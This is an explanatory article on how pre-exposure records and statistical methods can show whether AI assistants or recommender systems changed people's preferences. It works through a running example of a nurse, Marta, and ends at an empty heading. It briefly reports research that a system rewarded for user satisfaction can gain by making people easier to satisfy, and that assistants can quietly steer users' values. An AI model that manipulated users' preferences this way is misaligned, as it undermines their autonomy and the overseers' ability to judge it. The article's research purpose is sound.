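# Using pre-exposure records to tell authentic preferences from AI-induced ones

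## What is a pre-exposure record, and what is it meant to prove?

A pre-exposure record is evidence of what a person preferred before an AI system could influence her, such as a survey answer, a purchase, a diary entry or a signed instruction. AI assistants and recommender systems (software that selects or ranks the items a user sees) can change people's preferences as well as satisfy them. A person asked about her preferences after such a change will report only the changed ones, and an earlier record offers something to compare them with.

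Suppose Marta, a nurse, belongs to a survey panel, a group of people who answer the same questions every year. In March the questionnaire asks her to choose between a job near home with short hours and a job in the city with long hours and better pay. She picks the job near home and rates the importance of short hours at 8 out of 10. In June she starts using an AI assistant, at first for shift rotas and later for long evening conversations about money and her career. The following March she picks the city job and rates short hours at 4. Her brother thinks her first answer reflected what she really wanted and the assistant talked her out of it, while Marta thinks she has finally worked out what she wants.

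A preference is a disposition to rank or choose some options over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. When Marta ranks a job with short hours above another, she isn't claiming that short hours are better for everybody. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from two kinds of data, which Carson and Czajkowski's *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach* distinguishes by where the choice takes place. Revealed preference data come from choices in actual markets, and stated preference data come from choices in a survey. Marta's panel answers are stated preferences, whereas turning down a real offer from a city hospital would have revealed one. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Critics reply that people also have preferences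 about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win, and that a choice reflects beliefs as well as preferences.

Exposure is a person's contact with the system whose influence is in question. It can last minutes or years; *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day for a month so that researchers could see how their preferences changed. An induced preference is one that the person would not now have, or would have less strongly, without the system. An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own, and philosophers disagree about what makes it so. As a modest starting point, Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes authenticity as acting on desires that one endorses on reflection, and understanding oneself well enough to know which desires those are.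 Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint. Her wish to practise law fails the test of reflection even though no AI induced it. Marta's brother is therefore wrong to treat "induced" and "authentic" as opposites, since the first describes what caused a preference and the second describes whether it is the person's own.

### Kinds of record

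Survey panels repeatedly ask thousands of people the same questions in the same words, and they date the answers. But they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and the choices are usually hypothetical. Harrison (2024), in *Real choices and hypothetical choices*, notes evidence that people behave differently when the stakes are real. The way a question is asked also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when they read about survival rates and turn against it when they read about death rates, although the odds are identical. Other experiments get different preferences from the same people by asking them to choose, to rate or to name a price. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is already an intervention. Marta's first 8 may therefore partly reflect how the questionnaire was written.

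Real choices require people to give something up, which makes them harder to fake. But choices also depend on what was on offer, and they don't show the person's reasons. The Stanford entry gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only the untouched apple would wrongly conclude that Erna did not want it.

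Platform logs are far denser. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) works with the data a recommender would have, namely the lists of items it displayed and the item each user picked. Such a log doesn't record preferences, so a researcher has to infer them from the clicks by assuming a rule for how people choose given what they prefer. The recommender also chose the lists, so Marta's viewing history may predate her assistant, but it doesn't record her tastes before the video platform began to influence them.

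Conversation logs rarely show what a user's authentic values are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025, looking among other things for people whose value judgments were no longer their own. Since the transcripts seldom revealed this directly, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user handing moral judgments over to the assistant. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as later regret. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They found no such signs for distorted value judgments, but they warn that this does not mean none occurred. The warning seems right, because people who haven't noticed their values change have no reason to complain, and only evidence from outside the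 conversation could reveal the change.

Diaries and letters include the reasons for a preference, which clicks and tick-boxes leave out. If Marta wrote in February that she wanted short hours because her daughter was sitting exams that summer, her preference would probably end after the exams. But people often write when they are unhappy or with a reader in mind, and they may then stop for two years. Entries from different dates are also hard to compare because they are never about quite the same question.

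A formal directive is a record that its maker intends to be binding. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first instruction records both her ranking of foods and her view of how others should treat her later change of mind, and no purchase history could supply the second. The instruction leaves out anything she could not foresee when she gave it.

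### The four-step inference

Getting from Marta's two answers to her brother's conclusion takes four steps.

1. The record measured her earlier preference correctly.
2. Her preference has changed since.
3. The system caused the change.
4. The preference it caused is less her own than the earlier one.

Sometimes all four steps hold. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. He thinks the forest matters, but while discussing the decision with an AI assistant, he comes under pressure he doesn't notice to accept that economic needs should override it. If he had written to the council a month before that discussion, his letter would do what people want a pre-exposure record to do. But any one of the steps can fail even if the rest of the story is unchanged.

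*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film viewer who is still finding out which films she likes, so her early choices are experiments. Suppose she picks comedies for a month because she knows little else, though she would have liked documentaries right away. A recommender then draws her into true crime, which she watches every night and wishes she didn't. The recommender has changed her taste, and she disowns the result. But treating her first month as a record of her authentic preferences would send her back to comedies, which she never much liked.

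A person can give a different answer without valuing different things. Suppose Marta values the city job at 8 if it brings a secure pension and at 2 if it does not, and values the job near home at 5 either way. In March she puts the chance of the pension at 40%, so the city job is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 to her, and she prefers the job near home. Then the assistant finds the contract terms, which guarantee the pension. The city job is now worth 8 to her, so she prefers it, though she values each outcome as she did before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled preference change this way in 1977, with fixed values for outcomes and changing beliefs about which outcome will occur. In the same year the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences plus changed information, prices and incomes could explain even addiction and fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia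 of Philosophy expresses doubt that belief-based models can explain every case. Whether Marta's preference changed thus depends on what she was ranking, because she now ranks the jobs differently but still ranks the possible outcomes in the same order.

A system can also induce a preference without changing a person's answers, which is easier to miss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them on his own. His answers before and after are the same, but he holds a preference that he would not now hold without the system, which is what "induced" means. A two-option question can also miss a preference getting stronger. If Marta had ticked "short hours" in both years while a mild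 liking hardened into a refusal to consider anything else, her answers would not have shown the change.

A pre-exposure record can help show that a preference changed, but it can't show by itself that an AI caused the change. Suppose the lawyer in Brown's example wrote in her diary at eighteen that she wanted to paint. By twenty-two she wants to practise law because her parents wore her down, and in the same years she used an AI assistant to tidy her essays. The diary was accurate and her new preference is less her own, but the assistant had nothing to do with it. Separating an assistant's influence from the effects of parents, growing older and noise in the answers takes more than two dated entries.

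**Ownership.** Brown also imagines that the lawyer's wish to paint surfaced only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. The conversation in a sense constructed the desire, but Brown still counts such prompting as a way for people to find out who they are. If a chatbot had asked the question instead, it would have caused a preference that is more her own than the one on her law school application. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make a related point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose users may have come mainly to be influenced.

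A preference's origin may still matter. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras he has to sell. After he loses the job, a dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted. He remembers how he came to want them, and this is enough to make him disown the desire and decline to act on it. But he had deliberately induced that preference in himself, so an outside cause cannot be the only thing that makes a preference alien. Theories of authenticity disagree about whether coming first gives a preference any special standing.

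### Two baselines

Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that saying a system influenced someone requires answering "relative to what?" There are two natural answers. The earlier-preference baseline compares a person's present preferences with those recorded before exposure. The no-system baseline compares her present preferences with those she would have now if the system had been absent.

Let *p* be Marta's rating of short hours before she used the assistant, *r* her rating now, and *q* the rating she would give now had she never used it. The earlier-preference baseline measures *r* − *p*, and the no-system baseline measures *r* − *q*. The two agree only if *q* equals *p*, meaning that her rating would not have changed without the assistant. Suppose that Marta's daughter left home in August, and that this alone would have lowered Marta's rating from 8 to 3, but she now gives a 4. Her rating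 is four points lower than before she used the assistant, but one point higher than it would have been without it. In that case, her brother has the direction of the influence wrong, and the assistant has, if anything, been holding her back from the city.

The same kind of gap appears in real data, though it is smaller. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested whether talking with a language model shifts people's value priorities. The comparison group's priorities also shifted, by less and in a different direction, so the before-and-after change among people who had the conversation does not equal their difference from the comparison group.

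Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compare both baselines for recommender systems. They call the use of initial preferences "very crude" because people often change their minds on their own, and a system that aimed only to stay close to those preferences would try to stop them from changing. They propose instead to use the "natural" course a user's preferences would take without the recommender's steering. Ideally, this would be the course followed by a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely among it. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random, which is a workable approximation but still a recommender.

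The difficulty goes beyond recommenders, because "without the system" could mean several alternatives. Without her assistant, Marta might have seen a careers adviser, searched the web, or asked her brother, and each would have led to a different *q*. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison varies with the setting and suggest that for educational software it may be a human tutor. They add that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where a person's existing preferences perpetuate addiction, discrimination or violence. A large distance from either baseline is a sign of change or influence, but does not establish whether the influence was bad.

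A pre-exposure record supplies only *p*. Calling a preference induced is a claim about *q*, which no one can observe because it belongs to a life Marta did not lead. The record can serve as a starting point for estimating *q*, but the estimate also needs evidence about how people like her change.

Value learning is the attempt to use people's behaviour or judgments to infer what an AI system should aim at. The problem matters there because a system that has already shaped that behaviour is learning partly from its own effects. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that a system rewarded for satisfying people over time can gain by making them easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran point out that a score for satisfied preferences cannot distinguish such a system from one that respected its users' agency.

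## How can a change caused by AI be told from noise and from other causes?

Marta rated short hours at 8 one March and at 4 the next. Some of that difference may be noise, meaning variation in her answers that would appear even if her preference had not changed. She might have filled in one questionnaire after a night shift, or hesitated between two boxes. The assistant is only one possible cause of any difference that noise doesn't explain.

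### Reliability and regression to the mean

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. It runs from 0, when the answers are all noise, to 1, when they contain none. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the two sets of answers. They can also use two versions of a questionnaire, with different items measuring the same thing, so that people can't repeat remembered answers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a statistical guide for medical researchers, splits measurement error into faults in the method and short-term variation in the body. In preferences, the short-term variation would come from mood, tiredness or whatever was on the person's mind that day.

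Noise does not always cancel out. People who give an extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nothing about them has changed. This is regression to the mean, and *Regression toward the mean* credits Francis Galton with first describing it. An unusually high score often contains an error that pushed it upwards, while the next score comes with a fresh error that is as likely to push it down as up. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, a paper on judging whether psychotherapy clients have changed, use a formula that corrects for this:

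estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose the average panel member rates short hours at 5 and the question's reliability is 0.76. Marta's first answer was 8, so her estimated true score is 0.76 × 8 + 0.24 × 5 = 7.28. If nothing had happened to her during the year, the best prediction for her second answer would be about 7.3, so regression to the mean accounts for about 0.7 points of her four-point fall.

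The problem gets worse when researchers select people based on their first answers. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant moderates strong preferences, and recruits panel members who rated short hours at 9. With the same average and reliability, their second answers would average 8.04 even if the assistant had no effect. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial of 50 patients, with no comparison group, in which each patient's quality of life stays the same for three months. Their scores still change because the questionnaire gives slightly different results each time, and the patients who started lowest will on average appear to have improved.

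People may also start using an AI at an extreme moment. Patients tend to enter rehabilitation when they are doing badly, and *Regression toward the mean* warns that evaluators often credit the programme with a recovery that is partly a statistical effect. Similarly, if someone starts confiding in a chatbot during the worst month of her year, her answers will probably drift back towards normal whatever the chatbot tells her.

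### The same moral choice, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, pointed out that surveys of moral views usually question each participant only once, which is reasonable if answers are stable. They tested whether answers are stable with fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. Their results show how much people's answers change when no AI adviser is involved between one answer and the next.

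Each participant chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 such choices and took about 22 minutes. There were up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart, and people who finished the whole study took a little over eight days. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right so that people would not recognise the repeated choices.

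The repeated choices varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, Patient A would gain more years of life, but everything else favoured Patient B. In one of the hardest, A had waited longer (nine years against seven) and had fewer serious crimes (none against two), but B had more dependent children (four against two) and would gain more years of life (fifteen against ten).

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one of the two patients would gain nothing from the transplant and was certain to reject it. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. People who keep returning and paying attention probably give steadier answers than most, so the study may understate how much answers vary in an ordinary survey panel.

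On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder choices. A participant's usual answer is the patient she picked at least half the time, so this figure could not exceed 50%. A pre-exposure record allows a cruder comparison of one early answer with one later answer, and these disagree more often. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time and each answer is an independent draw, two of her answers will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. At the 6% end of the range, the same calculation gives 11%. So on choices like these, between a tenth and a third of people would appear to have changed their minds within days.

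Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. Two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then grouped participants by how steady their answers and models were. The 147 people who were steady on both counts relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many facts and changed the weights considerably. Some of that reweighting may also be noise, because a model fitted to only 60 noisy answers will vary between sessions even if the person's real weights are constant.

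Models fitted to early answers also lost accuracy. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on the same person's later sessions. For the least steady group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training, but only by a few percentage points over the remaining sessions. The rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session and just short of significant for the second. The difference between groups was larger. In a separate test that mixed early and late answers, the network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

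The test over time helps tell noise from change. If a person's weights stay fixed and her answers are merely noisy, a model of her will be wrong at a constant rate, however old its training data. A rising error rate means that the way she answers has changed, but she may have reconsidered her values or just got bored and started skimming. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which happened, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too.

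The researchers also argue that the reversals were more than random noise, since people reversed themselves more often on choices they found hard and when they weighed more facts. Random noise would produce the same pattern, which weakens this argument. In the kind of model the researchers use to measure difficulty, the probability of choosing A depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. With a gap of 4, a person picks A 98% of the time and, if asked twice, gives different answers in about 4% of cases. With a gap of 0.2, she picks A 55% of the time and gives different answers in about half of cases. Her values don't change in either example. Reversing a close decision after talking to a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot changed someone's values.

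### Answers that people construct when asked

So far, noise has meant error around a settled preference, but psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt that people always have one. They think people often work out what they prefer while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Keswani and colleagues draw on this work, including a paper by Paul Slovic, to suggest why the steadier participants used fewer facts over time. These participants may have started with a complicated way of deciding and simplified it as they learned what mattered to them. If so, their last session is a better guide to their preferences than their first. But mental fatigue could also explain the pattern, and then the first session would be the better guide.

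If Marta had never compared short hours with better pay until the panel asked her to, her 8 was a first attempt at an answer, not an inaccurate report of a preference she already had. She may have formed one only during her evenings with the assistant. The assistant may still have induced her preference for the city, but it would not have replaced an earlier one, so her brother would have no original preference to defend.

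Construction would also help explain why the same person can show different preferences when choosing, rating and pricing. In preference reversal, for example, people choose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) warns against treating every such mismatch as inconsistency, since choices and prices can both be noisy. Researchers have traditionally checked whether the two methods show the same percentage of people favouring the safe bet. The paper works out which pairs of percentages could arise from stable preferences plus noise, and treats only pairs outside that range as evidence against stable preferences. It also collects 323 earlier experiments to which such tests can apply.

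In the kidney study, the participants with the steadiest answers rated more facts as important than they seemed to use in their choices. A difference between a diary from February and clicks from June may therefore come entirely from the switch of method. A before-and-after comparison is much safer when both measurements use the same question in the same format.

### How large a change must be

Jacobson and Truax wanted to know when a single client's improvement is too large to be noise. Their reasoning takes three steps. If scores across people have a standard deviation of SD, the error in one person's score has a standard deviation of SD × √(1 − reliability). The difference between two scores contains two such errors, which raises the figure to SD × √(2(1 − reliability)). And when nothing has really changed, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 times that amount. This gives the threshold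 for a reliable change:

threshold = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − reliability))

In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. This 15-point rise is well above the threshold of 1.96 × 7.5 × √0.4, or about 9.3 points.

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, the experiment on conversations with language models, reports an average reliability of 0.76 for its short questionnaires in a trial with 100 people. At that reliability, the threshold is 1.96 × √0.48, or about 1.36 SD. The shifts later attributed to the conversations were between 0.37 and 0.51 SD. The comparison is approximate, because the reliability figure describes four broad value scores and the shifts concern a balance between them, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Even with all three short forms used together, at the highest reliability found (0.94),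 the threshold would have been 0.68 SD.

Suppose that everyone in a group really does move by half a standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.76 and normally distributed noise, about 11% of them would pass the threshold, compared with 5% of people who had not moved. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that someone moved, and failing to pass it is almost no evidence that they didn't.

Groups are easier to judge than individuals because errors tend to cancel in an average. With 50 people in each of two groups, and noise as the only source of variation, a difference of about 0.27 SD between the groups' average changes would stand out. Two measurements can therefore show that an AI system shifted a group's preferences, but they can rarely show that it caused a particular person's preference.

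*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found steady crowd preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. For pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the margin of preference in the first 50 votes correlated at 0.93 with the margin in the last 50. But when two models were close, even hundreds of votes were often too few to detect a real difference. These results combine many people's votes, so they don't show that any individual voter was consistent.

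More measurements would also help with individuals. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recommends measuring people at several different times, and averaging reduces the noise. If Marta had answered eight times before she first used the assistant and eight times afterwards, and the errors were independent, the threshold would fall from 1.36 to 0.48 SD. But few panels ask anything eight times in a short period, and repeated questioning might itself change what she thinks about her hours.

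A reliability estimate applies only to the interval over which researchers measured it. The figure of 0.76 comes from people who filled in the questionnaires one after another, whereas Marta's answers are a year apart. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports on a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, the correlation between the answers was only 0.47. Part of the change was real, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. But the average barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, so people had not all shifted together, though real changes in opposite directions could have left the average stable.

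| Measurement | Reliability or retest correlation | Threshold for one person's change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial risk question, two years apart | 0.47 | 2.02 SD |
| One short values questionnaire | 0.76 | 1.36 SD |
| Therapy scale in the worked example | 0.80 | 1.24 SD |
| Three values questionnaires together, highest figure | 0.94 | 0.68 SD |

The choice of reliability figure can decide Marta's case. Suppose that ratings of short hours have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a reliability of 0.76, the threshold is 2.7 points, and her fall of 4 exceeds it. With 0.47, the threshold is just over 4 points, and her fall is slightly too small. The first threshold tests whether her answer moved more than measurement error alone would move it, while the second tests whether it moved more than people's answers ordinarily do over two years, for any reason. The second is closer to what her brother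 needs to know, since people also change without AI assistants. Ideally the panel would supply a reliability figure for this question over one year.

### What an unexposed group adds

Even if noise can't explain the fall in Marta's rating, many things other than the assistant might. Her daughter may have left home, her rent may have gone up, or city hospitals may have started advertising for nurses. A simple before-and-after comparison counts the effects of all these as effects of the assistant. Averaging over thousands of users doesn't solve the problem, because it removes noise but not the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as a rise in the cost of living. The comparison treats one baseline, *p*, her rating before the assistant, as though it were the other, *q*, what her rating would be now without it.

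Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average *q* of a group, but not Marta's *q*. They recruit people who don't yet use the assistant and randomly choose who gets it. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in everything that might affect their later preferences, including things nobody thought to measure. Rents rise for both groups, and both contain parents whose children are about to leave. Researchers can therefore use the later average of the group without the assistant to estimate what the other group's average would have been without it.

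With random assignment, researchers can estimate the AI's effect without a pre-exposure record by comparing the groups' later answers. Earlier answers can still make the estimate more precise, but subtracting them from the later ones helps only if the two correlate at more than 0.5. The correlation for the financial risk question was 0.47, so subtraction would add slightly more noise than it removed. Using the earlier answer as a predictor in a regression avoids this problem. The record also lets researchers check that the groups started out alike and see whether people with different starting preferences responded differently.

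Experiments have their own limits. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) discusses trials that paid people to cut down on social media. The trials lasted one to twelve weeks, and participants knew which group they were in. One recruited only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102. Paying isolated individuals to stop also can't show what happens when a whole community takes up a technology at once. An experiment that gave Marta an assistant for a month would miss any influence that builds up over a year, or that reaches her through colleagues who use one too.

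Where nobody has assigned exposure at random, researchers often turn to difference-in-differences. They take the change among exposed people and subtract the change among unexposed people. Suppose both groups rate the importance of pay on a five-point scale. People who start using an assistant move from an average of 3.0 to 3.6, while people who don't move from 3.0 to 3.4. The estimated effect is

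(3.6 − 3.0) − (3.4 − 3.0) = 0.2

A before-and-after comparison would have given 0.6 as the assistant's effect, three times as large. The method effectively estimates *q* for the exposed group as 3.4, which is the group's starting point of 3.0 plus the unexposed group's change of 0.4.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, the exposed group would have changed by the same amount as the unexposed group. If the exposed group rose by 0.6 and would have risen by 0.1 without the assistant, the effect was 0.5, but if it would have risen by 0.6 anyway, there was no effect. The assumption is less plausible when people choose whether to use the assistant. Someone who is already thinking about leaving her job has more reason to start long conversations with it about her career, and her preferences may have been about to change faster than other people's even without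 it.

The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the unexposed group had moved from 2.0 to 2.4, the estimated effect would still be 0.2. Selecting people so that the starting levels match can even create a false effect, because of regression to the mean. For example, a researcher might pick people who first answered 3 from a population of assistant users whose average is 4 and a population of non-users whose average is 2. If the assistant did nothing and the measure's reliability is 0.76, the users' next average would be 0.76 × 3 + 0.24 × 4 = 3.24 and the non-users' would be 2.76. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimated effect of 0.48.

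Researchers can't test for parallel trends with a single pre-exposure record, because it shows only a starting level. They need at least two earlier measurements to see whether the groups were already moving apart. They must also assume that the unexposed group really was unexposed. If non-users came to care more about pay partly because of friends who had been talking to assistants, then the assistant caused part of the 0.4, and the estimate of 0.2 is too low.

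An estimate of 0.2 is also an average, so it could mean that every user moved by 0.2, or that a fifth of them moved by a full point and the rest did not move. In Marta's panel, the method might show that nurses who took up assistants came to care less about short hours than they otherwise would have, but it would not show whether Marta herself had changed.

### Television in Fiji and Facebook at US colleges

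Two studies of older technologies show how useful a comparison group is. They concern eating attitudes and mental health more than preferences, but they involve the same problem of inferring a technology's influence from records made around the time it arrived.

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Anne Becker and her colleagues studied ethnic Fijian schoolgirls in the province of Nadroga, where broadcast television arrived in 1995. They surveyed 63 girls within a month of its arrival and 65 girls at the same two schools three years later. The share with high scores on a test of disordered eating attitudes rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. No girl in the first survey reported making herself vomit to control her weight, but 11.3% did in the second. Many of the 30 girls interviewed in 1998 described wanting to look like characters on screen.

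The early survey makes this stronger evidence than interviews from 1998 alone would have been. But that survey was not strictly a pre-exposure record, since nearly all of the girls had already watched some television. It also left out dieting, which the researchers had believed to be rare, so there was no earlier figure to compare with the 69% of girls who reported in 1998 that they had dieted. Because the two surveys covered different girls, they could show a change in the community but not in any particular girl.

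The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. As Becker later noted, these were also years of rapid social and economic change. Fijians were moving from subsistence farming to paid work, which could have changed how girls thought about their bodies and their prospects even without television. The interviews make it plausible that television influenced the girls, because they named the programmes and the characters they wanted to resemble, but the interviews can't show how much of the increase came from television. To estimate that, the researchers would have needed to survey similar schools in the same two years in a place that television had not yet reached.

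Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006, so for a time some colleges had access and others did not. Braghieri and colleagues reconstructed the dates on which it reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page. Using a long-running national survey of student health, they compared changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. Their preferred estimate, from 359,827 responses, is that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this equals a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%.

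Selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, and students at the early colleges already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences removes such fixed gaps, but it would still give a wrong estimate if mental health at the early colleges had already been getting worse faster than at the others. The survey went back to 2000, so the researchers could check for this, and they found no sign of diverging trends between the groups of colleges in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. That comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends.

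A staggered rollout can also bias the estimate. A standard regression sometimes compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that have had it for a while. If the effect grows with time, the comparison colleges are getting worse too, and the estimate comes out too small. Braghieri and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer methods that leave out those comparisons, and still found a harmful effect, which grew over time. Researchers could study the staggered launch of an AI product in the same way while some places still don't have it.

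Even this evidence cannot show whether a particular student was affected. The survey did not ask about social media, so the researchers could not tell which respondents had Facebook accounts, although about 85% of students at colleges with access did. The estimate therefore combines the effect on users with any effect on classmates who never joined. The estimated shift of 0.085 SD is also too small to detect in a single student, because a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.76 would need a shift of 1.36 SD, sixteen times as large. The researchers could detect it only because they had hundreds of thousands of answers.

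## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Experiments on real users clearly show that recommender systems change what people watch and listen to. The evidence that they change tastes is weaker. On political attitudes, the results range from no detectable effect to shifts of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A change in what people watch is easy to mistake for a change in taste. If Marta's video platform fills her screen with crime dramas, she will probably watch more of them because there is less else to choose from. Her taste has changed only if she would now pick crime dramas more often than before from the same list.

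### Ratings and listening

Some of the early evidence came from three laboratory experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). They tested anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. In two of the experiments, people watched television programmes and rated them straight afterwards, having seen a prediction of how much they would like them. The researchers had altered some of the predictions, and people's ratings moved towards the false numbers. The effect was linear, so a prediction that was twice as far off moved ratings about twice as far.

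Someone who can't decide between three stars and four might borrow the system's number without liking the programme more, and the rating alone can't show whether their enjoyment changed. Either way, a rating given after seeing a prediction is a poor pre-exposure record. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars unprompted, the system predicts 4, and ratings move a fifth of the way towards predictions, so she gives it 3.2. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the recorded error is only 0.8, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* lists the measurement of a system's performance among the things that anchoring affects. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later examined whether other ways of displaying ratings would weaken the bias, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019).

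*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment, which measured podcast listening among about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. A random group got podcast recommendations based on the music they had already played, and the comparison group saw the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people streamed. It also made each person's listening less varied but listening across all users more varied, as would happen if football fans heard mostly football podcasts and keen cooks heard mostly cookery ones.

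Both groups used a recommender, so the experiment compares two systems and does not estimate what people would have played without one. The extra streams also don't show that people's taste for football or cookery grew. If tastes had changed, the two groups would keep choosing differently once they saw identical lists. Even a lasting difference could come from subscriptions rather than taste, because someone who subscribes to a podcast on the system's suggestion keeps getting new episodes after the suggestion is gone.

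### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Political opinions are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can ask about them directly before and after people see recommendations. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about the policy and returned about a week later to watch up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other participants were offered two from each side. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

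Three experiments followed this design, with final samples of 1,650, 1,679 and 2,715 people. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers used the earlier answers to sort people into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds, and to compare the later answers more precisely.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But people clicking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted lists held more videos from one side, so the shift can be explained without a change in taste. People's existing tastes did affect their choices. Under both kinds of list, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than random clicking would produce.

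Attitudes barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between slanted and balanced lists, and most comparisons showed none. The two exceptions came from the largest experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For comparison, a group would shift by 0.04 if 16% of its members moved one step on every five-point question.

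The questions were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. A fourth experiment recruited 1,032 people to test the popular idea that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos, and this time the researchers chose the whole sequence. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no detectable effect beyond that of sequences that stayed at the same level.

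Liu and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the session and did not follow up, so they can't say whether the small shifts lasted or whether months of exposure would produce larger ones. They acknowledge this, and also that they could have missed a small, susceptible group. The first survey was also probably not a true pre-exposure record for most people. They took it before using the experimental website, but they had presumably been using the real YouTube for years. If its recommendations had already moved them as far as recommendations could, another 23 minutes would have added little.

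### Bots that replay a viewer's history

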